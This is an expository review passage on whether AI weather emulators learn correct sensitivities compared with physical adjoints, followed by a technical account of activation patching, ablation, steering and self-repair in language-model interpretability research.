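Doyle and colleagues (2014) used the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional physics-based model, to map the sensitivities of Xynthia, a storm that moved from near the Azores to France in February 2010. The adjoint included the effects of clouds and rain. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the calculation with SFNO, an emulator descended from FourCastNet. Both studies defined $J$ as the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. SFNO takes six-hour steps, so the backward calculation passed through the network six times, which took minutes on one ordinary processor.

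The two sets of maps look much alike. In both, the wind energy depends most on a filament of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, inside a long band of moisture that runs from west of the Azores toward Portugal. Moistening the filament and drying the air beside it would strengthen the later winds. Both maps of sensitivity to the north–south wind have the same S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. SFNO's maps are smoother, with weaker peaks. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's sensitivity to the height field moved west, as it should when the prevailing wind carries weather east.

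They also tested the gradient with ordinary forecasts. They scaled the sensitivity map to about the size of typical analysis errors, at most about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature, and added it to the starting state. After 36 hours the kinetic energy had risen by up to 70 m²/s² in places. Subtracting the map lowered it by about as much, so the response was roughly linear. Moving the map 20 degrees west hardly changed the forecast, which shows that the effect depends on the perturbation's location. But all these runs compare SFNO's gradient with SFNO's own forecasts. The surface pressure also changed less than in Doyle and colleagues' physics-based runs.

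Two features of SFNO's gradient look suspicious. The first is a positive sensitivity to moisture high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical principle connecting moisture there to low-level winds 36 hours later, and they suggest that the network learned a spurious correlation. The second is a dependence on geopotential, the measure of height at each pressure level, so strong that it partly hides the influence of the other variables. They found the same strong dependence in two typhoons. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables, so it provides no geopotential sensitivity map to compare with SFNO's. The wrong two-variable emulator has a similar fault, because it is sensitive only to the height and not to the accompanying wind.

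Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison "purely qualitative". They judged by eye that the maps agree, without computing a score. The two models started from different estimates of the atmosphere and use different variables, levels and grids, and their definitions of kinetic energy differ slightly. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, though it made up only about 0.01% of the samples.

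Strong storms often draw in bands of moist air, so even a network that lacked the right structure and merely associated such bands with later wind would probably have some sensitivity there. The drying on either side of the filament is more specific and harder to explain by association. For a single storm, the result is moderate evidence that SFNO's response to moisture is right in the lower atmosphere.

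### A point in the jet stream

Tian and colleagues judged GraphCast and NeuralGCM much less favourably. To find out whether 4D-Var could use the emulators' gradients, they compared these gradients with those of MPAS-A, a global physics-based model. Their test used the state on 1 January 2022 and a point in the core of a jet stream at 250 hPa.

First, they changed the wind at that point and followed the response for six hours with the tangent linear models. In both GraphCast and MPAS-A, a wave-like signal spread downstream, though how far it spread and how strong it was differed. GraphCast also kept a strong signal at the original point, while MPAS-A did not. Air moving at 50 m/s, a typical speed for a jet stream, travels more than 1,000 kilometres in six hours, so the disturbance should have left that point.

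The next comparison used the temperature at the point as $J$ and calculated its sensitivity to the state six hours earlier. In MPAS-A, $J$ depended on temperatures upstream, in a wave pattern, whereas in GraphCast it depended on earlier temperature only at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to the wind was similar to MPAS-A's but noisier, especially from one level to another. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times too large, with the strongest signals mostly above the 250 hPa level.

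Tian and colleagues don't explain the signal that stays in place, but the way emulators compute a forecast offers a likely reason. An emulator that predicts the change and adds it to the present state has the Jacobian

$$M = I + \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The identity matrix alone would leave every disturbance where it started. To move a disturbance downstream, the learned term has to cancel it at the old position as well as create it at the new one. In smooth weather maps, neighbouring points have similar values, so a network can forecast well without cancelling it fully.

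NeuralGCM did better because its conventional solver for the equations of air motion gave its gradients recognizable upstream patterns in wind and temperature. But the gradients were noisy at several levels, particularly in temperature, and Tian and colleagues attribute the noise to the model's learned components.

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | SFNO | GraphCast, NeuralGCM |
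| Forecast length | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Forecast quantity $J$ | wind energy averaged over the Bay of Biscay | temperature at one point |
| Reference adjoint | COAMPS, with clouds and rain | MPAS-A, air motion only |
| Intended use | studying what drives storms | correcting the starting state in 4D-Var |

The two comparisons differ less in their findings than in their conclusions. Both found partly correct patterns upstream and questionable signals high in the atmosphere. The choice of $J$ probably explains some of the difference, because averaging over a region smooths out noise that a single point exposes. The intended use also matters, since someone studying a storm needs the main features of the map, whereas 4D-Var uses all of it. Tian and colleagues give the example of a single observation, which GraphCast's adjoint would turn into noisy corrections far from the instrument. The forecast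 might then fit that observation better but be worse elsewhere.

Humidity strengthens storms mainly by releasing heat when it condenses, but the MPAS-A adjoint used as a reference leaves out condensation. Its humidity sensitivities are therefore probably too small, and the factor of ten may overstate GraphCast's error. The missing condensation doesn't explain why GraphCast's temperature signal stays in place, so the temperature result is more convincing evidence of a fault in GraphCast.

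### A fluid with a matched adjoint

Chen and colleagues avoided these mismatches by studying a heated fluid, a system simple enough to have a matched adjoint. The fluid lies between a warm plate below and a cold one above, so warm plumes rise and cool ones sink, a flow called Rayleigh–Bénard convection. They simulated it in two dimensions on a 128-by-64 grid, using software that also generates the adjoint. The networks had the same grid and variables. They were trained on 50 simulations and tested on 20 others.

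The four networks shared the same loss function and optimizer. The forecast quantity $J$ was the average temperature of a small target region 20 steps ahead. Chen and colleagues compared each network's sensitivity map $\hat{g}$ with the adjoint's map $g$ in two ways:

$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\lVert \hat{g} \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}.$$

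The relative error $E$ is 0 for a perfect map, and the cosine similarity $C$, the pattern score, is 1 for an identical pattern.

| Network | How it connects distant points | Rank in forecast accuracy | Average $E$ | Average $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | attention along each axis of the grid | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | attention within shifting windows | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
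| AFNO | Fourier waves, made sparse | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | Fourier waves, with the shortest removed | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, and IFactFormer-RB's forecast error was below 0.06 even after 100 steps. Their sensitivity errors were much larger. On average, the sensitivity maps of three networks were further from the truth than a map of zeros, which would have $E = 1$.

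In one of Chen and colleagues' test simulations, the adjoint's sensitivity at early times formed a continuous band along the side of a plume that later moved into the target region, which means the forecast depended on fluid that had yet to arrive there. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this band. Swin Transformer broke it into patches of opposite sign and was too sensitive near the target, somewhat as GraphCast was in the jet stream.

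The discrepancies could have arisen because a gradient describes only infinitely small changes, so Chen and colleagues also ran larger perturbations through the simulation and each network. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well except at the largest sizes. Each network's gradient also predicted that network's own response, but that response differed from the simulation's. At every perturbation size, IFactFormer-RB was the most accurate network, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer. An ensemble forecast made with Swin Transformer would therefore have the wrong spread when the starting state is uncertain, even though its single forecasts are accurate.

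A check of total heat transport revealed part of the problem. Swin Transformer's error in this quantity grew steadily and eventually exceeded AFNO's, although Swin's overall forecast was better. A single total like this can show that something is wrong, but not which dependence is responsible.

As with the redesigned ACE emulator, network design changed the learned response although the training data stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that Fourier methods lose local detail and that attention windows break up the gradient, but they treat these explanations as hypotheses because the networks also differ in size and in how training proceeds. Four networks are too few to establish how often forecast skill and correct sensitivities go together.

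A high similarity score doesn't mean an emulator has learned the right rule either. In the two-variable atmosphere, the wrong emulator with the sensitivity $(0.81, 0)$ scores $C = 0.67$ and $E = 1.67$. The emulator that gradient descent finds from zero weights scores $C = 0.97$ and $E = 0.26$, better than any network in the convection experiment, but its response to a raised $h$ is 0.16 instead of 0.25.

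### Sensitivities can be worst where forecasts are best

How closely a network's gradient matches the true one can also vary from place to place within a single system. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network on Lorenz's 1963 system, three equations whose solutions circle one of two lobes and occasionally switch to the other. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Higgs and colleagues could calculate the true Jacobian at any state directly from the equations.

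The network's sensitivities were more accurate in the corridor between the lobes than on the lobes, even though its forecasts were worse in the corridor. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so many wrong sensitivities still give good forecasts. In the corridor, a small change decides which lobe the solution visits next, so a network with the wrong sensitivities would soon make large errors, and training corrects them.

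Higgs and colleagues scored agreement with a cosine, which may account for part of the pattern. In the corridor, one direction of change dominates the response, so a network that gets this direction right scores well there even if its other sensitivities are poor. They regard capturing the dominant direction as evidence that the network has learned the local dynamics, which is reasonable because that direction matters most for the forecast.

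They also warn against comparing different kinds of explanation. Some popular methods multiply the gradient by the input to estimate how much each input contributed to the forecast. In the two-variable atmosphere at $h = 1$ and $u = 2$, the contributions are 0.25 and 0.56 for the true system and 0.81 and 0 for the emulator. Both pairs add up to 0.81. In Lorenz's system, maps of these contributions had almost no correlation with maps of the gradient, so an adjoint is the wrong reference for them.

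### Three substitutes for an adjoint

Most real applications have no matched adjoint, including CTEFNet, the El Niño network that Chen and colleagues examined. It takes nine kinds of ocean and atmosphere map as input, was trained on data from 18 climate models, and makes useful forecasts up to 20 months ahead. Chen and colleagues calculated the gradient of the predicted Pacific temperature index for the peak months of 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021, averaged the gradient maps, and applied their three substitute checks.

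They first tested whether the pattern was consistent across events. They kept only the grid points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero, then left out one event at a time. The pattern held even when the omitted event was the extreme El Niño of 1982–83, 1997–98 or 2015–16. La Niña events gave broadly the opposite pattern. The map therefore does not depend on one unusual event, but a mistake that the network makes every time would be just as stable.

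The study tested the gradient against finite perturbations by changing the sea temperature and wind stress in three tropical regions along the patterns observed before each event. The network's forecast changed by nearly the amount that the gradient predicted. The gradient therefore describes how the network responds to changes of realistic size, but this test does not show that the physical system responds the same way.

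Work by Dobra and colleagues shows how little the self-consistency check can establish about physics. They used cBottle, a model that generates atmospheric states for a given map of sea temperature. Their gradients did very well on the check, predicting the model's own year-to-year changes in global radiation with a typical error of 0.07 watts per square metre, compared with 0.23 for the patch protocol. Yet the sensitivities they found in the Pacific were ten to a hundred times those of the patch protocol. Dobra and colleagues think the model may rely heavily on the day of the year, which their sensitivity map leaves out.

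Finally, Chen and colleagues compare the gradient with known mechanisms. CTEFNet's forecast rises with warmth in the eastern tropical Pacific and westerly winds over the tropical Pacific about nine months before the peak. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, letting more warm water spread east. The forecast also rises with cooling in the tropical North Atlantic and, closer to the peak, in the Indian Ocean. Earlier researchers have proposed ways that cooling in both oceans helps El Niño grow.

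Comparing a network's gradients with known mechanisms can expose a bad network, as it did with SFNO's sensitivity to moisture high in the atmosphere. Agreement is weaker evidence that a network has learned those mechanisms. The same links exist as correlations in the climate simulations used to train CTEFNet, and a network that had learned only the correlations would have similar gradients. Researchers have also proposed so many precursors of El Niño, in three oceans, that many patterns would match at least one. Chen and colleagues describe their result as consistency with established dynamics, not direct validation.

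Laloyaux and colleagues had only this last kind of check for GraphDOP, an ECMWF system that learns directly from satellite and ground observations, without a reanalysis. They computed how the predicted temperature on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on satellite measurements taken up to 12 hours earlier. Early in training the sensitivities were weak. By the end of training, the larger ones lay upwind, to the west of the island. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the sensitive region followed the low-pressure systems, moving further west as the forecast was lengthened from 24 to 72 hours.

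These patterns are sensible for a system that never received a gridded map of the atmosphere as input. But weather upwind predicts later weather whether or not a network has learned why, so the patterns' location alone is weak evidence that the network has learned causes. Laloyaux and colleagues call part of their interpretation "arguably speculations".

They also estimated how much each observation reduced GraphDOP's forecast error. Let $x_b$ be GraphDOP's own forecast of the latest observations, $x_a$ the observations themselves, and $r_b$ and $r_a$ the errors of the forecasts that start from each. The estimated change in squared error is

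$$e(x_a) - e(x_b) \approx (x_a - x_b)\cdot\left(M_b^{\mathsf T} r_b + M_a^{\mathsf T} r_a\right),$$

where $M_b^{\mathsf T}$ and $M_a^{\mathsf T}$ are GraphDOP's adjoints at the two inputs. Each observation's term in this sum is its estimated effect. Most types of observation reduced the error, and surface pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans helped more than those from Europe and the United States, as they also do in 4D-Var.

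Some of the effects came from faults in GraphDOP, though. The model is slightly too cold over northern Canada, so observations there that were warmer than its forecast tended to offset the bias and reduce the error, while colder ones tended to increase it. An observation can therefore appear valuable because it compensates for a defect in the model.

### Optimizing the starting state

The same ambiguity appears on a larger scale when researchers use gradients to change the starting state itself. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, started GraphCast from ERA5, measured the error $L$ of its forecast against later ERA5 maps, and moved the starting state $x_i$ a small distance down the gradient:

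$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. They repeated the step up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data.

After ten days, the optimized forecasts had 86% less error on average than the forecasts from ERA5, and each improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 cases with windows of up to 32 days, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days. The method uses the future weather to find the starting state, so it can't produce a real forecast.

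Vonich and Hakim argue from this that the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable for more than 30 days, twice the conventional limit. Their argument holds only if the changes correct errors in ERA5, but the changes could instead be compensating for errors in GraphCast.

To separate the two kinds of correction, Vonich and Hakim gave the optimized starting states to Pangu-Weather. If the changes brought the starting state closer to the real atmosphere, they should also improve another model's forecasts. At four days, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts became worse. In their earlier study of a single heatwave, both models had improved by similar amounts, which suggested that model error was unimportant. The larger sample suggests that much of the gain is specific to GraphCast, and Vonich and Hakim now describe the changes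 as a blend of the two.

The 21% could be too low as an estimate of ERA5's share because Pangu-Weather received less than the full correction. It uses only one of the two starting times that GraphCast needs, doesn't accept vertical velocity, and has a finer grid. The estimate could also be too high, because both emulators trained on ERA5, and a change that compensates for an error they share would also help both.

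The average change gives better evidence of a real correction. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements independently suggest that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so most of the gain came from changes specific to each date. A map of how much the changes vary from date to date also shows a faint web that matches the mesh on which GraphCast computes, so the changes partly reflect the model's own structure.

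Vonich and Hakim consider whether they may have created adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that exploit a network's quirks. They argue against this because attackers try to increase a network's error, whereas Vonich and Hakim reduced it. This isn't a strong defence, since some attackers also minimize an error, the distance from an output they chose. More convincingly, they argue that the changes are about as large as typical analysis errors and form coherent patterns, and that the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the sequence of maps the forecast has to match.

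The claim about the limit on predictability remains doubtful. In GraphCast, small differences between forecasts double about once a day after the first few days, so a tiny change at the start can alter a forecast weeks later. The optimization uses the weather that actually followed, so it can search for a change that steers GraphCast along the same path. That change need not match anything an observer could have measured on the first day. Vonich and Hakim found that windows longer than 14 days required increasingly fine adjustments and higher numerical precision, which fits this explanation. A stronger test, which they suggest as future work, would be to run the optimized states in a physics-based model.

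### What a gradient leaves out

A gradient describes the response at one state to changes too small to alter the dynamics. In the one-number system with noisy records, for example, the true slope at 0 is 6 and the network's is 1, so someone comparing gradients would reject a network that responds almost correctly to large changes.

A gradient can also predict a small response where the model's actual response is large. A gradient computed for one of Pangu-Weather's weak Atlantic lows would predict a small response, proportional to the change, however much the low was deepened. Even an accurate gradient would miss the threshold above which the lows intensified.

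Baño-Medina and colleagues expect emulators to give useful sensitivities beyond five days, where physical adjoints usually fail, because backpropagation doesn't assume that perturbations grow linearly. But a physical adjoint also follows a nonlinear forecast, and both calculations return a slope at one state. Vonich and Hakim had difficulty using the slope for windows longer than five days, so they lengthened the windows gradually.

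A gradient with respect to the input also does not reveal a network's internal mechanism. The split-path network, which computes the true rule through the two units $p$ and $q$, has the same sensitivity, $(0.5, 0.2)$, as a network that computes it in a single unit. Comparison with an adjoint could confirm the response claim for both networks, at least for small changes, but a researcher would have to change $p$ itself to learn whether it carries part of the effect.

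## Activation patching, ablation and steering in language models

In the split-path network, the unit $p$ carries 70% of the effect of $h$ on the forecast. An experimenter can measure this share by holding $h$ fixed and setting $p$ to the value it would have if $h$ were higher. Activation patching is the same operation in a language model, which has thousands of unlabelled candidates for $p$.

### One factual prompt, step by step

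The usual procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the program saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Louvre is in", and the program records the output scores.
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" again, but the program overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.

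The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of models that read damaged prompts, excluded every pair whose lengths differed.

The measurement starts from the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$, which is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Zhang and Nanda normalize it:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

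Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 3.0 in the patched run. Then $s = (3.0 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0) = 0.8$, so the patch restored 80% of the effect. The score $s$ is the ratio of the two sides of the equation that defined the mediation claim. A score of 1 means the activation carries the whole effect, and 0 means it carries none. Scores outside this range can occur, for instance when a component works against the right answer.

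The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and position, though the model's design fixes some of the results in advance. Patching the first word, "The", changes nothing, because the prompts are identical up to that point and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Patching the landmark's position before the first layer fully restores the score, because the prompts differ nowhere else. After the last layer, only the final position matters, because the model computes its prediction from that position. In the layers between, the score falls at the landmark's position and rises at the final position, which shows where attention moves the information from one to the other.

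### Two directions

An experimenter can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the clean answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

The two can give opposite results. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ feed a component $C$, which alone determines the answer, and that $A$ and $B$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

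| How $C$ combines $A$ and $B$ | Clean $A$ patched into the corrupted run | Corrupted $A$ patched into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 AND 0 = 0, nothing restored | 0 AND 1 = 0, answer lost |
| OR | 1 OR 0 = 1, answer restored | 0 OR 1 = 1, nothing lost |
| Sum | 1 + 0 = 1 out of 2, half restored | 0 + 1 = 1 out of 2, half lost |

An experimenter who only denoises will miss $A$ in the AND case, even though the answer depends on $A$. One who only noises will miss $A$ in the OR case, because $B$ alone preserves the answer.

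In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to leave out redundant parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues use both noising and denoising to classify the connections. Those that matter only under noising belong to AND gates, those that matter only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that matter under both belong to sums. The classification works only if both searches are equally strict. Otherwise, part of a sum may pass one test, fail the other and look like part of a gate.

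Sufficiency is also easy to misinterpret, because a sufficient activation may be just the last place the answer passes through. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Noising, with random words as the corrupted prompt, reveals the head, the neuron and the two input words. Denoising reveals only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Path patching tests individual connections between components by sending the replaced activation to only one chosen later component, while the others receive the original.

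### The corrupted prompt and the measure

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted one is "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that deal with the person. It will miss components that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries.

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words so that they don't have to find a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with word replacement, using noise three times as large as the normal spread of the model's token vectors.

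Zhang and Nanda first patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Meng and colleagues had reported such a peak in 2022 as evidence that the early-to-middle MLP layers recall facts. With word replacement instead of noise, the peak was barely visible, and across different settings noise gave peaks two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an illusion, partly because replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

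The second test used GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this behavior to a circuit of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, the name movers gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", they attended mostly to "John", which was now the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean activations of the heads that direct the name movers. The normalized logit difference returned to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise had damaged more than the information it was supposed to remove, so the first premise of the argument from intervention was false.

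The choice of measure also affects the score. If Rome and Paris were the only possible answers, the logit differences of 4.0, −1.0 and 3.0 would correspond to probabilities for "Rome" of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.95. The same patch would then score 0.96 instead of 0.8, because probabilities flatten out near 1. Probabilities also cannot fall below 0. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted name prompts, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Two heads in this circuit are known to lower the logit of the right name, and Zhang and Nanda detected both with the logit difference but only one with probability.

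They recommend the logit difference, but it has a weakness too. Suppose a patch only damages the model, so that "Rome" and "Paris" get equal scores. The logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0, and the patch scores 0.2 even though it restored no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

Patching several layers at once can also exaggerate a result. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a result applies to the window as a whole and can't be attributed to any single layer in it.

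Researchers have partly adopted these recommendations. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, swaps "apple" for "ada" and reports a normalized restoration score. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still measures the change in probability from patching in an attention head's average clean activation.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compares noise with neutral replacement words on the same 30 prompts, in a model where a trigger switches the output from English to French. Restoring activations recovered much less of the effect after noise than after replacement. In tests that switched the trigger off, noise produced scores above 100% because the corrupted activations suppressed both languages. Noise had inflated the peak in GPT-2 XL but reduced the measured recovery here, so experimenters cannot correct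 for noise by assuming that its errors always go in one direction.

### What a score of 0.8 supports

If the score of 0.8 came from the landmark's position in layer 10, it would support the claim that, in this model and for these two prompts, the activation there carries 80% of the effect of swapping the landmarks on the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Averaging over many pairs of landmarks extends the claim to prompts of the same kind, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it does not extend beyond the tested distribution of prompts.

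The claim doesn't carry over to other networks either, even closely related ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies one test to the Qwen3 models, which have from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt is the first line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers took a line ending in "bliss" and replaced the activation of that word with the one for "joy", a model ended the next line with "toy". The effect was hard to tell from zero in the two smallest models, but reached 0.48 at 4 billion parameters and 0.74 at 32 billion. These figures are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of prompts, but a researcher who had tested only the smallest model would have found no clear effect.

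The score also doesn't support any claim about the world. If a model were trained on texts that place the Colosseum in Madrid, an experimenter could follow the same three steps with "Madrid" in place of "Rome" and also get 0.8. The score compares only runs of the same network, whereas Hakim and Masanam could compare Pangu-Weather's winds with a theory. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) say explicitly that treating a network as a causal graph is not a claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

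### Ablation

In ablation, the experimenter replaces one component's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt and measures how much the model's answer worsens. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), the component's average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Ablation tests the effect of removing the component's contribution altogether, so it does not need the matched pair of prompts that patching uses to trace the effect of one difference.

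A component's output doesn't normally mean "nothing" when it is zero, though. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, treats zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the problem precise for prompts that ask whether a statement is true. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on a version with the opposite truth value, and $m$ the midpoint between them. In a rearranged form of their definition, setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

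$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 if the signal is removed and −1 if the neuron takes its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so their mean is $m = 2$. Zero ablation then doubles the signal on both statements instead of removing it. On the true statement it also reverses the signal, since $\lambda = (0-2)/(3-2) = -2$. On the false statement, $\lambda = (0-2)/(1-2) = 2$.

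Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the dataset has as many true statements as false ones, but the dose can be far from 0 when $a$ and $a'$ are close. With resampling, the dose depends on which other prompt the program draws. The experimenter therefore doesn't choose the dose in an ordinary ablation, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

### Steering

In steering, the experimenter adds a direction $d$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model runs:

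$$r' = r + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. A common way to find the direction $d$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the activations at the last token of each prompt within each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the response depends on $\alpha$. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of a character such as a psychopath, and put up to 128 examples of in-character answers in the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then suddenly, and then levelled off. Steering shifted this curve, so that the sudden rise came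 after fewer or more examples.

Their explanation is that the effects of examples and steering add up in the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the in-character answer. Suppose the log odds start at −4 and each increase in $\alpha$ adds 2. The probability then goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%, so a steering vector can seem to have little effect at one strength and a large effect at a slightly higher one. A model built on this idea predicted the results for strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98.

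Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, and the examples as evidence for it. The fit doesn't require this interpretation. The softmax function turns score differences into probabilities, so anything that adds a constant to the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would shift the curve in the same way.

A steering result shows that adding a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without the intervention. Strong steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, can also produce an activation that no prompt would.

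### Self-repair

An important component can show only a small effect under ablation because later layers often compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts and measured the change in each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's top answer.

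In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in what the head directly adds to that score. If resampling a head's output removes its contribution of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied widely across tokens, and ablating a head sometimes raised the right token's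 score.

Part of the effect comes from arithmetic. Before computing the scores, a language model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything else counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the score as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

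where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. With a score of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a divisor that shrinks by 2%, the score changes by about $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The rescaling alone has repaired more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda put its share of self-repair at about 30%, which they treat as a rough figure.

In one head they examined closely, the divisor shrank on every token under zero ablation and on about 91% of tokens under resampling. They therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

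Self-repair can change how components rank in apparent importance. If a head adds 1.0 to the score but self-repair makes up for 70% of its effect, ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3. Ablating a head that adds 0.4 and triggers no repair lowers the score by 0.4, so that head looks more important. Rushing and Nanda think that researchers looking for circuits will still find the main components, because a few matter far more than the rest, but may misjudge borderline ones.

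*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is close to the OR case, in which noising one part at a time has no effect.

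To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing rather than on the size of the disturbance. The method requires knowing the primary heads beforehand.

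Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that these components wait in reserve. They think most of them already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely removes what they were pushing against. Their test was to vary the dose gradually. A component that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump, while a standing opponent should change in proportion:

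$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct true-or-false verdict, and $\gamma$ is negative for an opponent. If $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, for example, the component lowers the verdict's margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only those two runs would think the component had switched on.

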